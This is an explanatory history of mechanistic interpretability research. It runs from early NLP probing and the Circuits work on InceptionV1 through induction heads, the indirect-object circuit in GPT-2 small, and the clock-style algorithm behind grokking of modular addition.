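# How AI labs set the agenda of mechanistic interpretability, from transformer circuits to sparse autoencoders

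## Opening up neural networks before 2021

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain what a neural network does in terms of the parts and computations inside it. Engineers choose an architecture, feed the network a great many examples, and let an optimisation procedure adjust millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good. The computations come from this training rather than from hand-written code, and nobody can look at the numbers and see why a given input leads to a given output.

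From 2021, a few teams at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, supplied much of the field's vocabulary and chose many of the problems that hundreds of researchers elsewhere worked on. These labs were chiefly Anthropic, and later Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) observe in *Mechanistic?*, a history of the term, that Anthropic's work often becomes a focus for the whole community. How far the labs led is open to dispute, because academics had been studying the inner workings of neural networks for years before 2021, and some of the ideas that made the labs' work famous resemble earlier ones.

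### Neurons, layers and probes

A neuron in a neural network takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. In many networks that function is the ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. With inputs 3 and 1, weights 0.5 and −1, and a constant of zero, the sum is 0.5 and the neuron outputs 0.5. If the inputs are swapped, the sum is −2.5 and the neuron outputs 0. This output is called the neuron's activation. The word can also mean the whole list of numbers that a network computes at one point while processing an input. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every input.

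Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Take the words "The dogs near the house", which a model should continue with "bark", not "barks". The model makes its prediction at the last word, "house", which is singular, so the information that "dogs" is plural has to reach that position. Attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head gives the tokens available to it weights that add up to one, and mixes information from them in those proportions. A head that puts most of its weight on "dogs" when processing "house" could carry the plural across. A transformer layer consists of several heads side by side, followed by a block of neurons that works on each token's vector separately.

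The heads and neurons add to a token's vector rather than overwrite it. If x is the vector entering a layer, the heads turn it into x plus the sum of their outputs, and the neurons then add their own output. Every layer reads from this running total, which is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total at "house" into a probability for each possible next token.

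A linear probe is an easy way to check whether the vector at "house" contains the information that the subject is plural. A researcher collects the vectors at that position from a few thousand sentences, labels each sentence by whether its subject is singular or plural, and fits a simple classifier to them. The classifier computes w·x + b (each number in the vector x times its own weight, all added up, plus a constant) and predicts "plural" when the result is above zero. If the predictions are also accurate on new sentences, a weighted sum can extract the information from the vector, and w gives a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to "plural". The probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model itself uses that direction when it picks the verb.

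*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the probe under that name and reported that the deeper the layer in a network, the more easily a linear classifier could separate the classes.

### Language models in computational linguistics

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computer science that deals with human language, took up such methods early. Saphra and Wiegreffe date the first focused studies of linguistic structure inside neural models to 2016. These mostly concerned recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and carry a state from one word to the next. By December 2018 there was enough work for a survey. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) organised much of this work around the question of what linguistic information a network captures, and traced its roots to before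 the deep-learning revival.

Two months earlier, the academics Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen had run the first BlackboxNLP workshop at EMNLP, a large NLP conference. Their report, *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2019), records 75 submissions and more than 600 sign-ups. The best-paper award went to Giulianelli and colleagues for a study of subject-verb agreement, the "dogs bark" problem. They trained probes to read the subject's number from a language model's internal states and tracked where and when the information appeared. When a probe made a mistake, they nudged the model's state in the direction that would have made the probe more likely to be right, and the language model's own results improved. This intervention is much better evidence than a probe's accuracy that the model uses the information.

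At the same workshop, Zhang and Bowman reported that probes for grammatical categories did quite well even on an untrained recurrent network with random weights. The network's states still reflect which words are nearby, and the probe can learn the rest by itself. A probe's success may therefore depend more on what the probe has learned than on what the model has. Alishahi and colleagues list four names then in use for this technique: auxiliary task, diagnostic classifier, probing and decoding.

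Interest grew with BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) probed BERT's layers and found the traditional steps of language analysis in their usual order: parts of speech, parsing, named entities, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). This order held on average, but on individual sentences the model could revise an early decision based on later ones. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) studied attention maps, the weights that a head assigns to each token. Many heads followed simple patterns, such as attending to delimiter tokens or to a fixed offset. Others picked out the direct object of a verb, the determiner of a noun or an earlier mention of the same person with high accuracy.

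Critics soon questioned how much attention maps explain. Other groups linked single neurons to sentiment, syntax or bias, but faced the objection that a large model cannot be reduced to a sum of individually labelled parts. Researchers would return to both arguments later.

By 2020 interpretability was a respectable subject in NLP. *The 58th Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2020), the proceedings of ACL, that summer's main NLP conference, lists "Interpretation and Analysis of Models for NLP" as one of four new tracks among 25. Alishahi and Chrupała were among the track's area chairs. The conference received a record 3,429 submissions that year. The field also had a workshop, a survey and a set of methods with known weaknesses. But studies of attention heads tended to describe each head by itself, and explained less about how several parts combine into a computation.

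### The Circuits thread

The other tradition began with images and with one company. In March 2020 a group of OpenAI researchers around Chris Olah opened the Circuits thread in *Distill*, an online journal known for interactive articles, and added to it until April 2021. They concentrated on InceptionV1, an image classifier with roughly 10,000 neurons, which is a lot, but few enough for a group of people to go through one at a time. The opening essay, by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, makes three claims:

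- Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and they correspond to directions in activation space. A feature here is some property of the input, such as the presence of a curve or a floppy ear. In the simplest case the direction is a single neuron.
- Weights connect features into circuits. A circuit is a subgraph of the network: a set of features and the weights that run between them.
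- Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. This is the universality claim.

Olah and colleagues called the claims speculative and compared them to three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the third of which was badly wrong. They also said that versions of their own first and third claims had been around before. They had only what they called anecdotal evidence for universality. Curve detectors and a few other simple features turned up in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network as well as in InceptionV1.

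Their best-documented circuit detects curves. Layer 3b of InceptionV1 has ten neurons that respond to curved lines with a radius of around 60 pixels, each preferring a different orientation. Their main inputs are simpler line and curve detectors in the layer before. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image, so a 5×5 grid of weights links an early curve detector to a later one. When the early neuron fires at a given spot in the grid, a positive weight there increases the later neuron's activation and a negative weight decreases it.

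When the grid of weights between an early and a later curve detector of the same orientation is drawn as an image, the positive weights form the shape of the curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. The later neuron therefore adds up evidence, at each point along an arc, that a short piece of curve runs in the right direction there. Early detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc and suppress the later neuron. If a later neuron prefers a different orientation, the whole pattern of weights is rotated to match. Someone who knows what the input neurons respond to can work out this procedure from the weights.

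An interpretation like this could still be wishful, and the group tested it extensively. For *Curve Detectors*, a follow-up article, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, and compared his labels with the output of one neuron, 3b:379. The neuron fired in 11% of cases. When it fired strongly, the image nearly always contained a suitable curve, but weak firing was a less reliable sign of one. Weighted by how strongly the neuron fired, clear and imperfect curves made up 55% of its activity. *Curve Detectors* attributes the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and a visualisation of what had driven the neuron did reveal faint curves that Cammarata had missed. That explanation is plausible, but 45% is a large remainder to explain afterwards. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve could also move the neuron's activation by several standard deviations.

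The better test came in January 2021, when Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of an artificial network by hand in *Curve Circuits*, following their own account of the algorithm. They compared its curve neurons with those the original network had learned in training. Both sets responded in approximately the same way to synthetic curves across a range of radii and orientations, which would be unlikely if the account were mostly wrong. However, the test covered only ten of the original network's roughly 10,000 neurons, all in an early layer, where the features are simple.

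Other neurons respond to several unrelated things. The standard example is 4e:55, a neuron in a later layer of InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. When the researchers generated images to excite the neuron as much as possible, they got eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate things, which suggests that the neuron isn't detecting some subtle visual quality that cats and cars share. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and they undermine the method of reading weights. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which can't be considered individually. In the same year Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas, working outside the thread, also described neurons that respond to unrelated concepts.

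*Zoom In* offered a guess about the cause. One layer of InceptionV1 has a clean car detector, which responds to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons and does little harm as long as dogs and cars rarely appear in the same picture.

Unusually for a publication, the thread was open to short articles and outside criticism, and its public Slack channel had more than 600 members by January 2021. Some people worried about the risks of advanced AI read it too. In an AI Alignment Forum post also titled *Zoom In*, Evan Hubinger recommended the essay for making concrete, testable claims on which one might "build a field".

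### Why "mechanistic"

In computer vision around 2020, interpretability mostly meant saliency maps. A saliency map highlights the pixels that mattered most to a classifier's answer, usually by calculating how much the score for a label such as "dog" would change if each pixel changed slightly. It can show that the classifier depended on the dog's snout, but not what the network computed from it. By 2018, several papers had cast doubt on the maps' reliability.

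Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to get away from this association. In posts from 2024, which Saphra and Wiegreffe reproduce, he recalled a walk with a senior colleague shortly before he left Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups. The colleague, put off by saliency maps, told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted a name that would make such people reconsider. At OpenAI, he used the term for the goal of finding out how a network's weights map to algorithms. In his conference slides from the time, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020), he described the problem as reverse engineering and remarked that this "generally isn't what interpretability research aims to do". He compared a network to a program whose variables have lost their definitions, so one must first work out what each neuron stands for, and then what the weights between them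 do.

That was a fair remark about computer vision, but it fitted NLP much less well, where saliency was a sideline and people had been probing internal states and intervening on them for several years. Saphra and Wiegreffe make this point forcefully. Both had published in the NLP tradition, so they have some stake in showing that it came first, but the record of the 2018 workshop supports them. The mismatch hardly mattered while the two groups worked on different kinds of model. It began to matter in 2021, when members of the Circuits team moved to Anthropic and turned to language models. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) describe two communities that grew up separately, partly because much of the mechanistic work appeared on blogs and forums. They also note that many people now class probing as a mechanistic method, although it is older than the label.

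### Signs of agenda-setting

The NLP researchers had many of the ideas first, but that is different from setting the agenda. A group sets the agenda when it changes what other people work on or how they describe their work. The evidence would be in shared vocabulary, the choice of problems, tools and released models, and people and money.

Influence is easiest to trace in vocabulary. Outside researchers (academics, independents, and staff of non-profits and start-ups) who talk about circuits and polysemantic neurons are using terms that the *Distill* group popularized. Influence also shows in where newcomers think the subject begins. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, popular tutorials often start their review of the language-model literature in 2021 or 2022, which leaves out the early BlackboxNLP years.

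Timing is the key evidence for whether a lab sets the agenda for which problems researchers study. If it does, outside work on a question grows in the months after the lab publishes it, and when the lab loses interest, others at least have to decide whether to continue. The case for the lab's influence is weaker if outsiders were already working on the question, or if they found the flaw that made the lab change course.

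Few universities can afford to train a large language model, or the additional networks that some interpretability methods need, so the models and tools a lab releases partly determine which experiments other people can run. A lab that publishes findings about a private model can still set the topic, but outsiders cannot check them on that model.

Labs' influence is harder to trace through people and money. Researchers move between labs and outside groups and take their research questions with them. Saphra and Wiegreffe name MATS, a training programme in AI safety research, as a main way into interpretability for newcomers from outside machine learning, and report that charities associated with effective altruism have given millions in grants for mechanistic work. Because those charities are not labs, their grants are evidence of a lab's influence only if the funder or the applicant took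 the topic from a lab.

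## Transformer circuits and induction heads, 2021–2022

In 2021 Chris Olah moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, newly founded by former OpenAI staff, and took the Circuits programme with him. Much of the team around him was new. Cammarata and Goh, who had worked with him on the curve detector research, appear in the new group's first paper only in the acknowledgements. *Distill* had gone on hiatus, so the group published on its own website, Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*. Its stated aim was to turn transformer language models into "human-understandable computer programs".

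The first paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, December 2021), studied tiny transformers with at most two layers of attention heads and no MLP layers, which are blocks of neurons. GPT-3, by comparison, has 96 layers and alternates attention heads with MLP layers. The team also ignored smaller details, such as a rescaling step before each layer. They considered those omissions cosmetic but called the missing MLP layers a major weakness.

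### The residual stream as a sum

The model looks up each token's vector in a table called the embedding matrix, E. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix, U, turns the final vector into logits, one score for each possible next token, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Since the heads only add to the residual stream, the final vector is the embedding plus the outputs of all the heads. Multiplying by U preserves sums, so each logit is also a sum of contributions from the embedding and each head.

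In the earlier example, "The dogs near the house", the embedding at "house" might contribute 0.5 to the logit for "bark", a head that has carried the plural over from "dogs" might contribute 2, and the other heads together might contribute −0.3. The logit would then be 2.2, with most of it coming from the head that carried over the plural.

Elhage and colleagues compare the residual stream to a communication channel because it does no processing itself. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head often works with 64 or 128. Two heads can therefore use different directions without interfering with each other. A later head can also read exactly what an earlier one wrote. Multiplying the earlier head's output weights by the later head's input weights gives the strength of that connection, even if twenty layers separate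 them.

In this framework, no single coordinate of the residual stream has special status, because the whole space could be rotated, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior. The Circuits team had studied InceptionV1 one neuron at a time, so their approach doesn't carry over to the residual stream.

### Where a head attends and what it copies

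Each head has four learned matrices: Q (query), K (key), V (value) and O (output). Write x_i for the residual stream at position i. To decide how much position i should take from position j, the head multiplies x_i by Q and x_j by K and takes the dot product of the results. Softmax turns these scores into the attention weights A_ij. The head then multiplies each x_j by V, mixes the results using the attention weights, and multiplies the mixture by O to get the vector that it adds to the stream. In symbols:

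score(i, j) = x_iᵀ (QᵀK) x_j

output(i) = Σ_j A_ij (OV) x_j

An attention head's query and key matrices appear only as the product QᵀK, and its output and value matrices only as the product OV, so the head can be separated into two circuits. The QK circuit determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit determines what it copies from there and what effect that has. If a researcher records the attention weights on a text and holds them fixed, the rest of an attention-only model is linear, so the logits are weighted sums of contributions from the input tokens.

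These products are large matrices, but they have low rank. With a residual stream of 768 dimensions and a head size of 64, V reduces 768 numbers to 64 and O expands them back to 768. OV has almost 590,000 entries, but it can read from only 64 dimensions of the stream and write to only 64. The same limit applies to QᵀK. Running a model with the multiplied-out matrices would be very slow, but they are useful because each one describes a complete step, whereas V or K alone produces numbers in the head's internal code.

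### Paths through small models

A transformer is normally written as a product, with one factor per layer. Elhage and colleagues then multiply out this product into a sum in which every term is a path from an input token to the output logits.

A transformer with no layers has only one path. If t_i is the current token (as a vector with a 1 in that token's place and zeros elsewhere), the logits are UE t_i. They depend only on the current token, so the best the model can do is learn bigram statistics, which are how often one token follows another, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

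One layer adds a path through each head h:

logits(i) = UE t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (U O^h V^h E) t_j

The matrix U O^h V^h E has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Its entries show how much attending to one token raises or lowers the logit of another. A similar table, EᵀQᵀKE, shows how strongly each token attends to each other token. Together they describe what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, patterns of the form "A … B C" in which the current token B attends to an earlier token A, making C more likely. In "keep … in mind", for example, "in" attends to "keep", which raises the logit of "mind".

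The tables also explain an odd mistake. Suppose the same head also handles "keep … at bay". Then "in" and "at" both attend to "keep", and "keep" raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay". The head cannot link "in" specifically to "mind", so it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The team found many such bugs in the weights. This was an early case of predicting a model's errors from its weights, though a trivial one.

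By one statistical test, 10 of the 12 attention heads in the one-layer model copied, meaning that attending to a token raised that token's own logit. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table for a single head has 2.5 billion entries. These entries alone don't determine the output, because earlier tokens compete for attention weights that must sum to one. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the model to understanding a large database, because they know the algorithm but nobody can keep all the contents in mind.

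In a two-layer transformer, a head in the second layer can use the output of a head in the first through its queries, keys or values, which the team calls Q-, K- and V-composition. V-composition chains two copying steps, moving information from one token to a second and then to a third. When the team removed all such chains from a two-layer model, its loss barely changed. K-composition turned out to be much more important.

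### An induction head by hand

*Researchers Gain New Understanding From Simple AI*, an April 2022 article in Quanta Magazine, illustrates a limit of one-layer models. Given "Doctor Smith went to the store because Doctor", such a model can predict "Smith", because it learned in training that "Doctor" should attend to common surnames and that attending to "Smith" should make "Smith" more likely as the next word. If the doctor has the made-up name "Gigamuru", the model fails because it hasn't learned these associations for that name. A person or a two-layer model would have no trouble predicting it.

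The two-layer model uses an induction head to predict, for example, what follows the second A in the sequence A B C A.

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity into a separate part of the residual stream. Position 2 now contains both "B" and "preceded by A".

In the second layer, the induction head makes its query from the current token, which is A. It makes its keys from the "preceded by" part of each position. Suppose a match scores 6 and a mismatch scores 0. Softmax then gives these attention weights:

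| Position | Token | Preceded by | Score for the query "A" | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing | 0 | 0.2% |
| 2 | B | A | 6 | 99.3% |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.2% |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.2% |

The head attends almost entirely to position 2. Its OV circuit copies the token there, which raises the logit for B. If B comes next, the same procedure finds C, the token that followed B earlier, and the model can keep repeating the sequence. The match depends only on whether two tokens are the same, so it works for "Gigamuru" as well as for "Smith".

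In the notation above, the current token t_i's score for position j contains a term t_iᵀ (EᵀQᵀK O′V′E) t_(j−1), where O′ and V′ belong to the previous-token head. The induction head works because this term makes the score for a position depend on the token before it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) points out that a single layer can't produce this, because a head's score there depends only on the tokens at positions i and j.

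To test the account, Elhage and colleagues gave the model random tokens repeated three times, so that knowledge of English couldn't help, and the heads still attended to the right positions. The researchers also checked the weights. If the account is right, the matrix in the matching term and the matrix that copies should both map tokens mostly onto themselves, which shows up as positive eigenvalues (numbers that describe how much a matrix stretches particular directions, and whether it reverses them). All the induction heads had strongly positive values for both. The paper notes that positive eigenvalues don't prove that a matrix copies, but a random matrix would have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones.

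The team later corrected its diagram of which heads feed into which, because a bug in its linear algebra library had affected it. The corrected version still had the link from the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The hand-worked circuit is therefore the simplest version of what the model does, and the trained model has more composition than the first edition suggested.

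Induction heads also bear on the older argument about attention maps. An induction head's map shows that the head attends to "Dursley", the token it then predicts, but not why it attends there. The reason lies in the previous-token head a layer below, whose own map shows only that it attends one token back. Studies that described heads individually would have missed the connection between the two.

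Little of the mathematics was new, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledged. Dong and colleagues had already derived the same expansion into paths. A pseudonymous LessWrong user, Nostalgebraist, had used the linear structure of the residual stream for the "logit lens", which applies the unembedding to earlier layers to see how a prediction develops. Anthropic's contribution was to use these observations to explain a model's behaviour from its weights, and to name the parts. It also released exercises, videos and a visualisation library called PySvelte. It published only a description of Garcon, its tool for examining the internals of large models.

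Academics reacted favorably. Yonatan Belinkov, who co-wrote the 2018 survey of analysis methods in NLP, told Quanta Magazine that the work was "interesting, promising, kind of unique and novel", and noted that it covered "the very simple case".

### A sudden change early in training

In the second, far more ambitious paper, from March 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size.

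In-context learning usually means that a model learns a task from a few examples in its prompt. Olsson and colleagues measured it more broadly, by how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text, where it has more context, than earlier ones. Their score is the difference between the model's average loss at the 50th token and at the 500th. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, so lower is better. A difference of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, on a geometric average.

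"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) defined induction heads by their behaviour, so that the definition would work in models whose weights the researchers couldn't interpret. A head counted as an induction head if, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, it attended to the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raised that token's logit. The definition doesn't specify how the head does this.

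The study covered 34 models in three series. Two series had models with one to six layers, one with attention heads only and the other with MLP layers as well. The third consisted of Anthropic's full-scale models, from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The team saved copies of each model during training and compared them.

In every model with more than one layer, the in-context learning score jumped from below 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then hardly changed. Induction heads appeared in the same window. The change was big enough to leave a visible bump in the overall loss curve, which averages over so many tokens that most new abilities wouldn't show. One-layer models didn't form induction heads, and they had neither the jump in score nor the bump in loss.

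The first paragraph of *Harry Potter* illustrates the change. After the jump, models were much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", a mistake induction heads would make, because "Dursley" had followed both earlier cases of "Mrs".

### From coincidence to cause

Induction heads may not have caused the improvement in in-context learning that coincided with their formation. Olsson and colleagues themselves suggested that models might first learn to combine heads across layers at that point, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms at the same time. The evidence for large models was also coarse, since the team had only about 15 saved copies of each, compared with 200 for each small one.

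They therefore changed the architecture. In a "smeared key" model, each head can blend the key at a position with the key from the position before:

new key(j) = s · key(j) + (1 − s) · key(j−1)

The model learns s, which lies between 0 and 1. The blend replaces the previous-token head, so a one-layer model should be able to form an induction head. With smeared keys, one-layer models did show the jump, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual. The experiment is good evidence that this mechanism is sufficient to improve in-context learning in small models, but it doesn't rule out that large models also use other mechanisms.

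The most direct test was ablation, which means removing a head from the trained model and measuring what happens. The team ran more than 50,000 ablations. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated nearly all in-context learning. The effect was also clear in small models with MLP layers, but it was harder to interpret because removing a head also disrupts any in-context learning that may come from heads and neurons working together. One induction head in the six-layer model with MLP layers had the opposite effect on the in-context learning score, and nobody knew why.

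Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on the full-scale models. The compute needed for a complete set grows quickly with model size, since larger models have more heads and each test takes longer to run. For these models they relied on correlations and examples. They found three heads in the 13-billion-parameter model that met the behavioural definition of an induction head, and two of them also did something more abstract. One attended from a word in a French or German sentence to the matching place in the English version. The other worked on invented lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the line names a month or a colour and whether it names an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type. Olsson and colleagues suggest that such heads follow the same rule as simple induction heads, but match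 tokens that are similar in meaning rather than identical. They could not verify this in the weights.

Their own grading of the evidence is unusually frank:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

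The "Medium" rating in the last box seems generous. The argument for large models rests on their curves looking like those of small ones. That is some evidence, but larger models have many more heads, and Olsson and colleagues accept that other combinations of heads could contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do.

The score is another reason for doubt. After the jump, it was about the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters, even though larger models are much better at picking up a task from examples in the prompt, the ability that made in-context learning famous. Olsson and colleagues found that large models gain most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten tokens of a text, which a score that starts at token 50 misses. So even if induction heads accounted for the whole score, they might explain much less of what most people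 mean by in-context learning. Jacob Hilton of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine at the time that the paper was "not purporting to explain the entire mechanism", only to show that induction heads seemed to be involved.

### What later work added

Later work supported the existence of induction heads. In a note added to the framework paper in February 2023, Olah reported that several researchers had reproduced the general results. He also mentioned work by von Oswald and colleagues showing that a repeated mechanism similar to an induction head could fit a linear model to examples in the prompt by imitating gradient descent, the standard procedure for training networks. This made it more plausible that a copying mechanism could support more sophisticated computation.

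*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) examined the sudden jump in a simpler setting, using transformers trained on Markov chains, sequences in which the probability of each symbol depends only on the one before. The models had to infer these probabilities from the sequence they were given. If A has been followed by B three times and by C once, a good estimate of the probability that B will follow the next A is about three quarters. The models learned to do this with what the paper calls statistical induction heads, which use the counts of all earlier pairs.

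The models trained on Markov chains learned in stages. At first they treated all symbols as equally likely. Then they relied on how often each symbol had appeared in the sequence, ignoring order, before switching rapidly to the correct solution. The researchers found evidence that the simpler strategy delayed the better one. This helps to explain why induction heads might appear abruptly. But these models had little else to learn, so the experiment can't show how much of a large language model's in-context learning comes from such heads.

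The stronger claim from 2022 was still not established two years later. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues wrote that induction heads "may be critical" for in-context learning. They called the evidence that the heads exist robust, and the heads' appearance at the time of the jump an interesting coincidence. They also noted that little was known about how the heads emerge or how much they vary.

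### The missing neurons

About two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters are in its MLP layers, which the framework leaves out. It covers less than the remaining third, because many attention heads in a full model use the output of MLP neurons or produce input for them. By 2022 outside researchers had begun to trace attention circuits in larger models with these tools, but the neurons remained unexplained.

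The obstacle is partly mathematical. Path expansion works because an attention layer is linear once its attention weights are fixed, so its matrices can be multiplied together. A neuron applies a nonlinear function to its input, which prevents this. Elhage and colleagues saw no way forward except the Circuits team's approach to InceptionV1, which was to find out what each neuron responds to and then read the weights that lead in and out of it.

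They had reasons to expect this to work. The curved function should encourage each feature to line up with a single neuron, and an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so features should have more room. But they had little success. Some neurons about 5% of the way through a model responded to groups of short phrases with similar meanings, but most neurons fitted no simple description. The team suspected superposition, the hypothesis from *Zoom In* that networks spread features over shared neurons. If that was right, reading the weights neuron by neuron would fail for most of the model, and researchers would first have to identify the features.

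## How outside researchers took up circuit analysis, 2022–2023

Anthropic found induction heads in models it had trained, and it kept the large models private. Outside researchers who wanted to try circuit analysis on a real language model often used GPT-2 small, which OpenAI had released in 2019. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, few enough for a researcher to test every head.

### Finding the indirect object

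In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right next word is "Mary", the indirect object. All five worked at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, and one also worked at the University of California, Berkeley. They chose the task partly because it can be solved with a simple rule, which is to pick the name that isn't repeated.

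They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the difference between the two names' logits. Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56 in favour of the correct name, or odds of about 35 to 1. The model ranked the correct name above the other 99.3% of the time.

The researchers developed a method called path patching to find the heads responsible. It uses a second version of each sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Ruth gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but no name is repeated, so there is no single correct answer. The researchers ran the model on the original sentence but replaced one head's output with its output from the second version. They let the replacement act only along a chosen path, such as the direct route from the head to the logits, which separated the head's direct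 effect from its effect through other heads. If the logit difference fell sharply, the head had been carrying information about the names along that path. They started at the output and worked backwards, first to the heads that write the answer and then to the heads that influence those.

The main steps they found for the sentence about Mary and John are these:

| Heads | Where they act | What they mostly attend to | What they do |
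|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | Second "John" | First "John" | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | Last word, "to" | Second "John" | Steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | Last word, "to" | "Mary" | Copy the name, which raises its logit |

Wang and colleagues also found induction heads in an unexpected role. Two of them attended to the word after the first "John", as an induction head should, but later heads used their output as a pointer to the position of the first "John" rather than as a prediction of the next word. The researchers did not work out how the later heads did this.

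More surprisingly, when the team removed all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The team guessed that the model had developed these backups because of dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. Backups make deletion an unreliable test of a head's importance, since deleting a head that normally does most of a task may barely change the result. Two further heads consistently lowered the correct name's logit, perhaps to stop the model from being too confident.

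The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. To test it, the researchers replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with that head's average output over sentences with three unrelated names. The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads scored about as well, so this measure can't show whether a circuit is complete.

Wang and colleagues therefore added a harder test. If a circuit contains everything the model uses, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should damage both equally. This held for random groups of heads and for whole classes. But when the team searched for the worst groups, it found gaps of up to 3.09 between the two, almost as large as the original logit difference. The circuit also left out the neurons. The researchers kept all the MLP layers running, and the model couldn't do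 the task at all without the ones after the first layer.

Wang and colleagues took many of their concepts and methods from Anthropic, including the residual stream, the split of each head into QK and OV circuits, and the tests for induction heads. But their circuit was made of whole attention heads at particular positions in the sentence, whereas the circuits in the *Distill* articles were made of features. Researchers can list attention heads without first deciphering polysemantic neurons, which made the method much easier to apply. Wang and colleagues also added numerical tests, and they published the result of the one their circuit failed.

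People still use the circuit as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the task because the right answer is a single token and there is earlier work to compare results with. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit but credits it to Anthropic instead of the outside researchers.

### Addition on a circle

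The neurons that Anthropic's framework had left out were easier to understand in a much smaller network. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, where 100 plus 50 is 150 minus 113, or 37. Neel Nanda had co-authored both of Anthropic's transformer papers and was by then working independently. The other authors were two independent researchers and two researchers at Berkeley.

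The network trained on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of these right but nearly all the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose quickly to almost 100%. Power and colleagues had reported this delayed jump in 2022 and named it grokking.

By studying the weights, Nanda worked out that the network places each number at a point on a circle and adds angles. For a frequency k, the number a gets the angle 2πka/113, which the network stores as a sine and a cosine. The attention heads and neurons combine these values to get the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b, using the identities taught in school trigonometry. The output weights then compare the result with every candidate answer c:

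logit(c) ≈ Σ_k α_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The cosine is 1 when c is the correct answer. A single frequency would not clearly pick out that answer. With k = 1, for example, a candidate that is off by one still scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the five cosines add up to 5 at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere. A candidate that is off by one scores about −2.

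The evidence for this account is unusually strong. The formula explains 95% of the variance in the logits. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the network markedly worse, and removing everything except them cut its loss by 70%. Simple expressions in a single frequency described 433 of the 512 neurons well. This network was trained on only one task, though, and no one had comparable results for the neurons of a language model.

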